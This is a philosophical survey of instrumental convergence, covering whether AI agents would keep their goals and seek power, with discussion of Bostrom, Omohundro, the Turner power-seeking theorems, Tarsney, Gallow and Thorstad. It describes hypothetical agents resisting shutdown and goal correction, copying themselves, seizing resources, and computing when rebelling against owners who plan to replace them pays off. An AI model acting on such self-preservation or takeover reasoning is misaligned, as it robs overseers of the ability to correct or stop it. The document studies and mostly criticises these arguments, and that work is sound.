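One might still object that Marian is irrational over the two days as a whole. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For instance, a writer who means to finish a book might put it off every day, although no single day's delay makes a difference. But the writer wants to finish the book the whole time, whereas Marian stops wanting a blue wall. Haase also objects that Tenenbaum's theory seems to make it irrational to abandon all of one's particular ends. If it did, an agent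 whose only end was making paperclips could rationally give up that end, but only if it adopted another.

### Foreseeing the change and caring about the result

Some goals matter to us only while we have them. A man who plans to eat ice cream this evening wouldn't mind losing his taste for it this afternoon. The timing paper describes Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Most of us would find nothing to criticise. But Gandhi doesn't want people to be killed, whether or not he would mind at the time, so losing this goal would be a disaster for him.

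A participant in the online discussion expresses the difference mathematically. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the agent's present way of valuing states, and V_t the way it will value them at time t. The agent could maximise either of these quantities:

Judging by present values: E[Σ V_0(s_t)]

Judging by future values: E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

Suppose the paperclip agent can keep its goal and make 1,000 paperclips tomorrow, or switch tonight to wanting cakes and make 1,000 cakes. If it judges by its present values, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 0, so it keeps the goal. If it judges by its future values, both options score 1,000 and it is indifferent between them, but it would score higher by switching to wanting grains of sand, since far more than 1,000 already exist. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2016. What they call hedonistic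 agents, which evaluate the future by the goals they will have then, modify themselves, while agents that evaluate it by their current goals resist the change.

Southan says he assumes neither formula. On his view, dropping a goal need not satisfy an agent, but it doesn't frustrate the agent either. An agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer had that goal. Such an agent seems possible, and it would have no instrumental reason to stop people from correcting its goals. The participant who offered the formulas would welcome agents like this, but says no attempt to describe them mathematically has yet been satisfactory.

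Another participant, Seth Herd, suspects that what Southan describes isn't a goal. If an employee tells his boss that finishing a report is his goal but doesn't care whether he finishes it, he isn't really telling the truth. Southan accepts that he needs to say more about this. He tells the participant who offered the formulas that anything an agent pursues for its own sake should count as a final goal, partly because we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence will care about things the way humans do.

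We can tell which agents would protect what they want without settling what the word "goal" means. The paperclip agent, as Bostrom describes it, foresees what would happen if it changed and wants there to be paperclips whether or not it goes on wanting them. It would therefore refuse a pill like Gandhi's, even if no rule of rationality prohibited taking it. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, and objects only to deriving this from instrumental rationality alone.

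### Agents that have to work out their ends

So far, the agent has known exactly what it wants. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence with complex goals might not, and that this gives some hope that it would behave well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Any goal that captured what humans care about would be too complex to write into a program, so a superintelligence would have to learn it.
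- To learn a complex final goal, an agent has to reason about what its own ends are.
- There are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, and a superintelligence would see this especially clearly.
- Its reasoning about its own ends could therefore extend to the ends of others, which would make it ethical in nature.

The second step gives reflection a larger role than Müller and Cannon's argument does, because this agent has to reflect before it can know what to pursue. Suppose someone wants to be a good friend and wonders whether that means telling a friend an unwelcome truth. She has to decide what being a good friend involves, rather than find a means to an end she already understands. She might compare the case with others she feels sure about and revise her general idea of friendship to fit them.

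But she seems to need a standard for choosing between the candidates. If she has one, that standard looks like her real final goal, and she must either have had it from the start or have chosen it by yet another standard. Petersen (2020) raises this problem himself in *Machines learning values* and proposes that an agent could blend many simpler final values into a complex one. A care robot might start with some concern for its patients' comfort and independence and for telling them the truth. It could test each concern against the others without consulting a further goal that ranked them all.

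The third step, about the lines between agents, is weaker. An agent's goals may shift gradually, and it may share some of them with its copies and successors, so there may be no exact point at which its own goals end. But day and night have no exact boundary either, and people can still tell noon from midnight. The robot could recognise that its goals overlap with a stranger's and still give no weight to the stranger's other goals.

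The result of this kind of reasoning also depends on the agent's initial values. If the robot began with only a liking for obedience and quiet, it might make its values perfectly coherent by sedating its patients. Petersen's argument gives some reason to expect an agent with complex, partly humane goals to think about other people's interests. It gives less reason to expect this of the paperclip agent, because that agent has already settled on a single goal.

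### When moral reflection could change an agent's ends

Uncertainty about its goal gives an agent a reason to reflect that doesn't conflict with protecting the goal. Suppose the care robot's goal is to do what is good for its patients, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this means keeping them comfortable and a 40 per cent chance that it means keeping them independent. If acting on the correct reading is worth 100 and acting on the wrong one is worth nothing, acting immediately on the likelier reading has an expected value of 60. If finding out which reading is correct would reduce the value by 10, finding out first would be worth 90. The robot would be foolish to fix its present best guess in place, and a moral argument about autonomy might help it find the correct reading.

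How much such an argument influences the robot depends on what the robot is uncertain about. If its goal is to do whatever its builders meant by "good", it will treat ethics mainly as evidence of what they had in mind. If it then learned that they meant "profitable", even the best argument for respecting patients' autonomy would no longer influence it.

Moral reflection can also change an agent whose goals conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if staying alive would help an agent achieve one of its goals, it may not serve the agent's goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a goal. A father who loves both his children and competitive chess might take a pill to end his interest in chess, giving up something he wanted in order to have more time with his children. An agent that wants to make paperclips but has some concern for human life might weaken either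 desire, depending on how strong each was and how much its plans for paperclips threatened people.

An agent that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is the most open to moral argument. Suppose it starts as a utilitarian and someone persuades it that promises matter for their own sake. It will give up its aim of maximising well-being and start keeping promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good, but it will still want to do what is right. The argument for goal preservation then favours morality, because it gives the agent a reason to resist anything that would make it stop caring about right and wrong. But the agent can act only on its own moral judgement, so if it accepted a bad argument that it ought to kill people, its wish to do what is right would give it a reason to kill them.

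## Why power is useful for almost any goal

An agent is better able to achieve almost any goal if it keeps that goal, survives, understands the world and has plenty of energy. This is true whether it wants to make paperclips, cure malaria or calculate digits of pi. All these things add to its power, meaning its ability to influence which outcomes occur. Philosophers noticed how widely useful power is long before anyone applied the idea to machines.

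### Hobbes and Rawls on all-purpose means

Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good" in *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). The definition does not specify what the good is. Some powers are natural faculties, such as strength and eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, are useful partly because they help people acquire more power. Hobbes thought power therefore grows faster as it accumulates, as a heavy body gathers speed.

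In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He thought even a man content with a moderate living would seek more power, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. This is why kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. But Hobbes also observed that people who want comfort or knowledge tend to obey a common power, because it protects them. They can get the security they need from a ruler without ruling anyone themselves.

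John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what they want from life. They would still want a larger share of what he called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because these are useful for almost any plan of life. Some might turn out to have religious reasons for living in poverty, but Rawls pointed out that nobody would force them to accept their full share. Rawls wanted a fair way to compare people's shares, whereas the AI researchers who took up the idea were trying to predict the behaviour of machines whose goals they didn't know.

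### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to share several subgoals besides protecting their goals. He called these subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The systems would try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and behave like rational economic agents. They would also protect their own existence and their means of measuring success, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently.

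His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because then it could play no more games. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, since space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal and its own goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone.

Omohundro argues for rational economic behaviour on the grounds that inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a system that can examine its own design to remove such flaws if doing so takes few resources. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies may lose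 little by leaving them alone, and saves the effort of finding them.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people who file a tax return feel no urge to, but do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. His own list has five convergent instrumental goals, which agents with most final goals would have reason to pursue: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

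He gives exceptions to each. A program that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Technology that an engineer would consider better may also be worse for a given agent, as mechanised looms were for handloom weavers.

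Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would have an especially strong reason to acquire resources. It could colonise much of the universe by building and launching one self-reproducing probe, so even a small benefit could make this worthwhile. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences and computers. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting the paperclips in case it had made a mistake, provided that acquiring the resources required no sacrifice and it had nothing better to do. But agents with more primitive technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile.

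These examples make it plausible that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power. They leave open how to count goals and what it would mean for power to be useful for most of them.

### A theorem about most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first precise answer. It models the world as a finite set of states, like the possible positions in a video game. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's final goal.

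The agent may care less about later rewards, so a reward of r that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t × r, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that makes the discounted total as large as possible. V*_R(s) is the total the agent gets if it starts in state s and follows an optimal policy.

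Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as follows, where E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step. For example, an agent that receives x at every later step has a discounted total of x × γ / (1 − γ), and multiplying this by the fraction gives x. A state's power is therefore the reward per step that the agent could achieve from then on, averaged over possible goals. This is narrower than the ability to influence outcomes, because influence counts only as far as it lets the agent get more reward.

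Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A permanently shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two places will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine places, its power would be 9/10.

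These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If we include only agents that want to be shut down, no state gives them more power than being shut down. To say what holds for "most" goals without choosing a convenient average, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and rearrange its values among the states.

Imagine an agent that can end up permanently in a workshop, in a garden or shut down. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and the workshop or garden does in the other four. The count is the same for any three different rewards, even if the agent's designers originally gave shutdown the highest one. In the paper's sense, one option beats another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first option as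 favour the second.

The proof that options are useful relies on swapping rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms, and the room on the right offers everything the room on the left does, plus one more option. Whenever a reward function makes the left room better, we can swap the rewards of the matching places in the two rooms to get a reward function that makes the right room better. So at least as many reward functions favor the right room as favor the left, and sometimes more do because of the extra option.

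Few real choices are as symmetrical as the one between these rooms. A second result requires less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that care about their average reward in the very long run and so don't discount the future. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of possible final conditions. Shutdown is usually a single condition that the agent can't leave, so if at least two other final conditions are available, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In the paper's Pac-Man example, moving left means death, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's usual scoring.

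### How much the theorem predicts

If the values of the workshop, the garden and shutdown are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best one time in three. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would be best one time in a hundred.

Independence alone isn't enough for this result. If the values of the workshop and the garden always fall between 0 and 1, and the value of shutdown between 2 and 3, shutdown will always be best, even if all three values are independent. AI developers try to give their systems particular goals, so the goals of real systems may be nothing like a random draw. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises this as one objection to using the theorem to predict disaster.

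The benefit of keeping options open also depends on the agent caring about the future. If γ is 0, the agent considers only its next reward, so the two rooms are equally likely to be the better choice, provided the reward for entering each comes from the same distribution.

The action that leads to more power can even be the wrong one for most goals. Power is an average over goals, so a large benefit for a few can outweigh a small cost for many. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second route is best with probability 2/3. A traveller can reach more cities from a large airport than from a small one, but the large airport may only be a detour if the city she wants is one of the few that the small airport serves.

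The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. By this standard, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version of their measure that counts only what an agent could achieve with the policies it knows about. Under this version, an agent gains power by learning, even if nothing else in the world changes.

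They say explicitly that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They do conjecture that agents that discount future rewards only slightly would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't involve resources or other agents.

### Power as a range of available lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. He represents a situation as a decision tree in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, so it fixes the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's situation determines which lotteries are available, one for each strategy, and the agent chooses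 the one with the highest expected utility. It can also choose at random between strategies, so any mixture of these lotteries is available too.

Having more power means being able to choose from a wider range of lotteries. To test whether this is useful for most goals, Tarsney considers agents whose utilities are random, subject to three conditions that express our ignorance of their goals. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely an assignment of utilities is. No range of utilities may have a probability of zero. The agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or that every value is equally likely.

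He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two situations, and some definition of power ranks one above the other:

- Weak convergence: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the less powerful one.
- Strict convergence: the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful situation.
- Absolute convergence: the agent chooses the more powerful situation with probability 1.

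In each case, the claim has to hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions.

On Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent can't do worse by moving to the more powerful situation, because it can still choose whatever it would have chosen before. Some agents will prefer one of the new lotteries to all the old ones, and the rest will be indifferent between the two situations. If indifferent agents toss a coin, a random agent is more likely than not, though not certain, to choose the extra power, so power in this sense is strictly convergent.

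Tarsney's second definition, interiority, requires the wider range to extend beyond the narrower one in every direction. Suppose one situation gives each of three outcomes a fixed chance of 1/3. A second starts from the same chances but lets the agent move up to a tenth of the total probability from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can do better in the second situation by moving probability towards the outcome it prefers, so this kind of power is absolutely convergent.

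Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that these first two results are elementary, but argues that they have consequences worth knowing. For example, an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. Suppose its present situation is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one is worth 0.9, and a failed attempt to gain power is worth 0. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below one third, because at one third the attempt is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9 = 0.6, the same as its present situation.

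The definitions also cover survival, information and resources, which are on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the range of lotteries, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Money and energy may widen the range in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this claim requires a good deal of idealisation.

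A more serious limitation is that these definitions rarely apply. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither situation includes everything the other offers. Someone who takes a job in Paris can do many things she couldn't do in Rome, but she can no longer have lunch in Rome every day.

### Ignoring which outcomes an agent controls

If we don't know what an agent wants, control over one pair of outcomes should count as much as control over another. Tarsney therefore offers two more definitions, which let us relabel the outcomes before comparing ranges.

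**Permuted inclusion.** One situation gives more power than another if, after some relabelling, it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. This is close to what Turner and colleagues do when they rearrange rewards. It yields only weak convergence, as the following choice between two situations shows:

| | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
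| First situation, only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second situation, one lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second situation, other lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the only lottery in the first situation becomes one of the lotteries in the second, so the second situation gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will choose the first situation, an agent with the opposite preference will choose the second, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery makes no difference because it appeals only to agents that would have chosen the second situation anyway.

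**Permuted interiority.** Tarsney's last definition requires that, after relabelling, the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction. Suppose one situation gives outcome 1 a 60 per cent chance and outcomes 2 and 3 a 20 per cent chance each. A second situation gives outcome 2 the 60 per cent chance, but also lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that cares only about outcome 1 will choose the first situation, where that outcome has a 60 per cent chance instead of at most 25 per cent. But an agent that only slightly prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and strongly dislikes outcome 3, will choose the second so that it can make outcome 3 less likely. Tarsney proves that, because of agents like this, power in this sense is always strictly convergent, though not absolutely convergent.

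### Why no definition ranks every choice

Tarsney proves that if we assume only his three conditions about an agent's utilities, no measure of power can be used to predict, for every pair of situations, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof works for three or more outcomes. With three, the agent chooses between two branches. On the removal branch, it can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. On the boosting branch, it can raise one outcome's chance to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

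An agent that gives two of the outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0 prefers the removal branch. There it can eliminate the outcome it doesn't like and get an expected utility of 1, while the best it can do on the boosting branch is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0 prefers boosting, because it gets 3/5 there and 1/2 on the removal branch.

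Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are close to the first type, and another in which nearly all are close to the second. In both, which outcomes the agent likes can still be random. Ranking removal above boosting would make our prediction fail badly for the second distribution, and the reverse ranking would make it fail for the first. Ranking them equal would make it fail for both.

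One natural measure of power is the highest probability an agent could give to each event, averaged over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes. If we leave out the events that are certain or impossible, three events contain a single outcome and three contain two. On the removal branch, the agent can give any single outcome a probability of up to 1/2 and any pair up to 1, which averages 3/4. On the boosting branch, the figures are 3/5 and 4/5, which average 7/10. By this measure, removal gives more power, but agents that want only one of the outcomes will still choose boosting.

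Agents want different kinds of control, which makes it difficult to predict what they will choose. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly needs to avoid the few it hates, while one that is hard to please needs help getting the few it loves. Knowing a little more about their goals can be enough to predict their choice. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 to it, its worst 0 and the remaining one m. Removal is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting is worth 3/5 + m/5, so removal is better whenever m is more than 1/3. If every value of m between 0 and 1 is equally likely, two agents in three will choose removal.

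### Near-absolute power

The problem of ranking situations disappears when one of them gives an agent absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can also produce any lottery over outcomes by choosing between them at random. Its options therefore include all those available in any other situation, so no other situation could be worth more to it, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy.

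No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but coming close is nearly as good. Suppose that in the example with three outcomes, the agent could give any outcome it chose a 95 per cent chance, leaving the other two with 2.5 per cent each. The agent that likes only one outcome would get 0.95, far more than the 0.6 it could get by boosting. The agent that likes two would get 0.975, slightly less than the 1 it could get by removal. An agent might therefore do better in another situation than with near-absolute power, but only slightly better.

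This makes the argument from usefulness strongest for agents that could gain control of nearly everything. Tarsney thinks it may have little bearing on agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Even near-absolute power might not be worth pursuing if the attempt required great sacrifices or the agent was already likely to get most of what it wanted. These results also don't cover agents that object to power-seeking itself.

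### Power without losers

In his early work, Hobbes wrote that "power simply is no more, but the excess" of one person's power over another's. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, gives the example of two people racing to grab an apple. The slower runner's speed is useless to him because the faster one gets there first. Field argues that even in this early work, Hobbes mostly used "power" for people's own faculties, and added the comparison to explain who succeeds. She also points out that the comparison doesn't fit friendship, because friends can achieve more by combining their powers.

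In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can also have power without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any of them suggested a topping, the others would agree. Each can bring about any possible order with certainty, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once.

This depends on everyone being willing to give way. If two of the friends insisted on different toppings, neither could be sure of getting their choice unless the other lost the power to block it. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive whenever agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean taking it from others. The paperclip agent and the people whose atoms it could use are much more like the two runners than the friends who defer to each other.

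## From the usefulness of power to the pursuit of it

A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people set out to become billionaires. Gallow says the money would be useful to him, but he cares more about the time it would take to earn it, even before he considers how likely he is to fail.

Bostrom argues that things like resources would help agents with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The billionaire example shows that this doesn't follow. People often miss the gap because they say that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain power. This can mean either that having power would help it, which is fairly easy to establish, or that trying to get power would be rational for it, which is what we need to know to predict its behaviour.

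Thorstad adds that an agent may pursue power without pursuing much of it. He hopes for a salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Almost nobody tries to take over the world. An argument that the pursuit of power will lead to disaster therefore has to show that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

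His main target is the argument of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

- People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan in pursuit of goals, and will be able to afford them.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
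- Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith conditions each premise on the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the six probabilities. If each were 80 per cent, the result would be 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. The fourth premise relies on the usefulness of power. Carlsmith writes that an agent with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". The strength of the premise depends largely on how often that condition holds.

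### When a gamble on power pays

Suppose an agent can live quietly or try to gain power, and the attempt may fail. Let q be the value of living quietly, w the value of succeeding, f the value of failing and p the probability of success. The attempt has an expected utility of p × w + (1 − p) × f. If success is better than failure, this is greater than q only when

p > (q − f) / (w − f)

Suppose gaining power is worth 0.95 to an agent, and trying and failing is worth 0.1. If living quietly is worth 0.6, the agent should try for power only if its chance of success is above 0.5/0.85, or about 59 per cent. If the agent is already doing well, and living quietly is worth 0.9, the chance has to be above 0.8/0.85, or about 94 per cent.

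An agent with little to lose will accept much worse odds. If its owners are about to replace it, so that doing nothing is worth only 0.15, a 6 per cent chance of success is enough for it to rebel. The paperclip agent may also accept poor odds, because its utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips. If it could make a million by cooperating with people, a billion by overpowering them and none if it failed, it would rebel if its chance of success were better than one in a thousand.

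The value of success has to include everything the agent dislikes about achieving it. If Thorstad's conscience makes a successful robbery worth less to him than his ordinary life, no chance of success is high enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The same could be true of seizing power for a machine that cared about people.

Some defenders of Bostrom's inference reply that acquiring power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. The objection holds for drawbacks such as boredom or guilt, but the probability of failure also depends on ability. A brilliant strategist is more likely to win than a mediocre one with the same desires, so greater intelligence can make a risky attempt to gain power worthwhile without changing what the agent wants.

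### Agents with random desires

If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we can ask how often a random set of desires would lead it to seek power. Gallow represents desires by giving every possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent more. A "world" is a complete way things could turn out, including what the agent does. A fair model has to allow for desires about conquest itself, because an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its work to conquer humanity, even if conquest gave it more digits later.

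He then assumes three things about these numbers. Each world's number has the same average, μ. It is as likely to be a given distance above μ as the same distance below it. And knowing how much the agent likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

It follows that for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because each possible agent has an equally likely mirror image, which dislikes each world as much as the original likes it, measured from μ, and so has the opposite preference between the two acts. This holds even if one act is to seize a power station and the other is to do nothing. The result is consistent with Tarsney's, because he compares situations in which the agent still has choices to make, whereas each act here fixes the probability of each world.

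With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that the numbers for all worlds come from the same bell curve. How widely the expected utility of an act A varies across random agents is then proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. An act that is certain to lead to one world scores 1. An act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability scores √(4 × 1/16), or 1/2, because good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either very attractive or very unattractive. An agent chooses only its favourite, so the times when the certain act comes last don't count against it any more than the times when it comes second. In Gallow's illustration, the agent has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the act that leaves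 least to chance, 33 per cent for the next and 29 per cent for the one that leaves most.

This bias doesn't necessarily favour power. An agent that makes itself cleverer can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so it may leave more to chance. A plan to exterminate people could also leave more to chance, because it may depend on how they fight back.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between outcomes a and b. It can keep its present desires, or adopt new ones that will make it choose a. If it cares only about the outcome, keeping its desires can't lead to a worse one, and will lead to a better one if it prefers b. If it also cares about whether its desires change, it has three options to compare, which are getting a with new desires, getting a with its present desires, and getting b with its present desires. When all three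 are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three. This supports part of Bostrom's prediction, whatever the answer to the timing problem.

The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one each day, and ends when the agent takes one. A random agent has only a one-in-ten chance of liking the first prize best, so it will probably wait. Some philosophers think a rational agent should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. Others think it should predict what it will want to do at each later stage and take that into account now. Gallow finds the bias on both views.

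He warns that this isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans start with roulette, so a random agent that chooses between whole plans will probably play. The example is artificial, since survivors in real life usually go on making choices. But it shows that Gallow's result can't establish by itself that agents will protect themselves. He also points out that a world without humans might offer fewer choices, because other agents force us to make decisions.

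### What the power theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues showed that, under most rearrangements of its rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting itself be shut down. Thorstad argues that this falls far short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent's resistance to being switched off doesn't show that it would try to overpower humanity, though it would make the agent harder to stop if it were already trying to do so. And if power means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, an agent could seek power to save whales.

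Thorstad tests the theorem with a place he calls Dreamland. In the original example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down forever. He replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the rooms offer, so the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there at least as much as entering either room.

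If this result is right, it seems we could easily make AI safe by telling dangerous agents about Dreamland. The natural response is that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and would care about them no more than about being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this response, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting the states on each side, which is what made shutdown look unattractive.

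The paperclip agent would certainly stay out of Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep-counting it offers, because there are no paperclips there. Dreamland therefore wouldn't protect us from this agent, but the example supports Thorstad's wider point. We can predict what the agent will do because we know what it wants, and counting states adds nothing to the prediction.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make some crime the best option. Yet his preference for helping her isn't just luck. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more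 dangerous.

A defender could reply that the theorem is about what happens when training goes wrong. Suppose training gives a system the intended goal nine times in ten, and a random rearrangement otherwise. If three outcomes out of four are harmful, as in Thorstad's example, the chance that the system prefers a harmful one is 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5 per cent. This is a sensible use of the theorem, but the result depends on how often training fails and whether its failures resemble random rearrangements, neither of which the theorem establishes.

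*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also examines an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligence moves resources between regions of the universe. If the agent doesn't care what happens in our region and can make better use of our resources elsewhere, it will take them. This result comes closer to predicting disaster, but it applies only to an agent that is indifferent to us.

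The same paper objects that such models assume machines would be wise enough to overpower humanity and too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. Thorstad is right that a simple model of reward-seeking may describe a sophisticated mind badly. Training may reward a system for producing good text, for instance, without giving it the goal of earning that reward. But an agent could fully understand the case against conquest and not be moved by it. Thorstad recognises this possibility and asks his opponents to show that advanced machines would be unmoved.

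### Rather than what?

On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case for alarm fails once we say what "promotes" means.

Bostrom seems to think that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This requires a baseline for comparison, and one option is doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who is certain to get the job if he does nothing and will lose it if he does anything. Doing nothing is what he should do, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does, so by this standard it doesn't promote his goal.

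Another answer is to compare his chances after the act with his chances before it. Suppose the same man is 88 per cent likely to publish regularly, 10 per cent likely to publish sporadically and 2 per cent likely not to publish. His chances of tenure in these cases are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001, so his overall chance is about 0.91. Publishing sporadically lowers it to 0.75, so on this view it works against his goal, even though it is much better than publishing nothing.

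Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with not publishing at all, but not compared with publishing regularly. He then imagines someone warning us that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever his goals are. The warning sounds terrifying until we learn that Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison. We would be in danger only if he had no other options.

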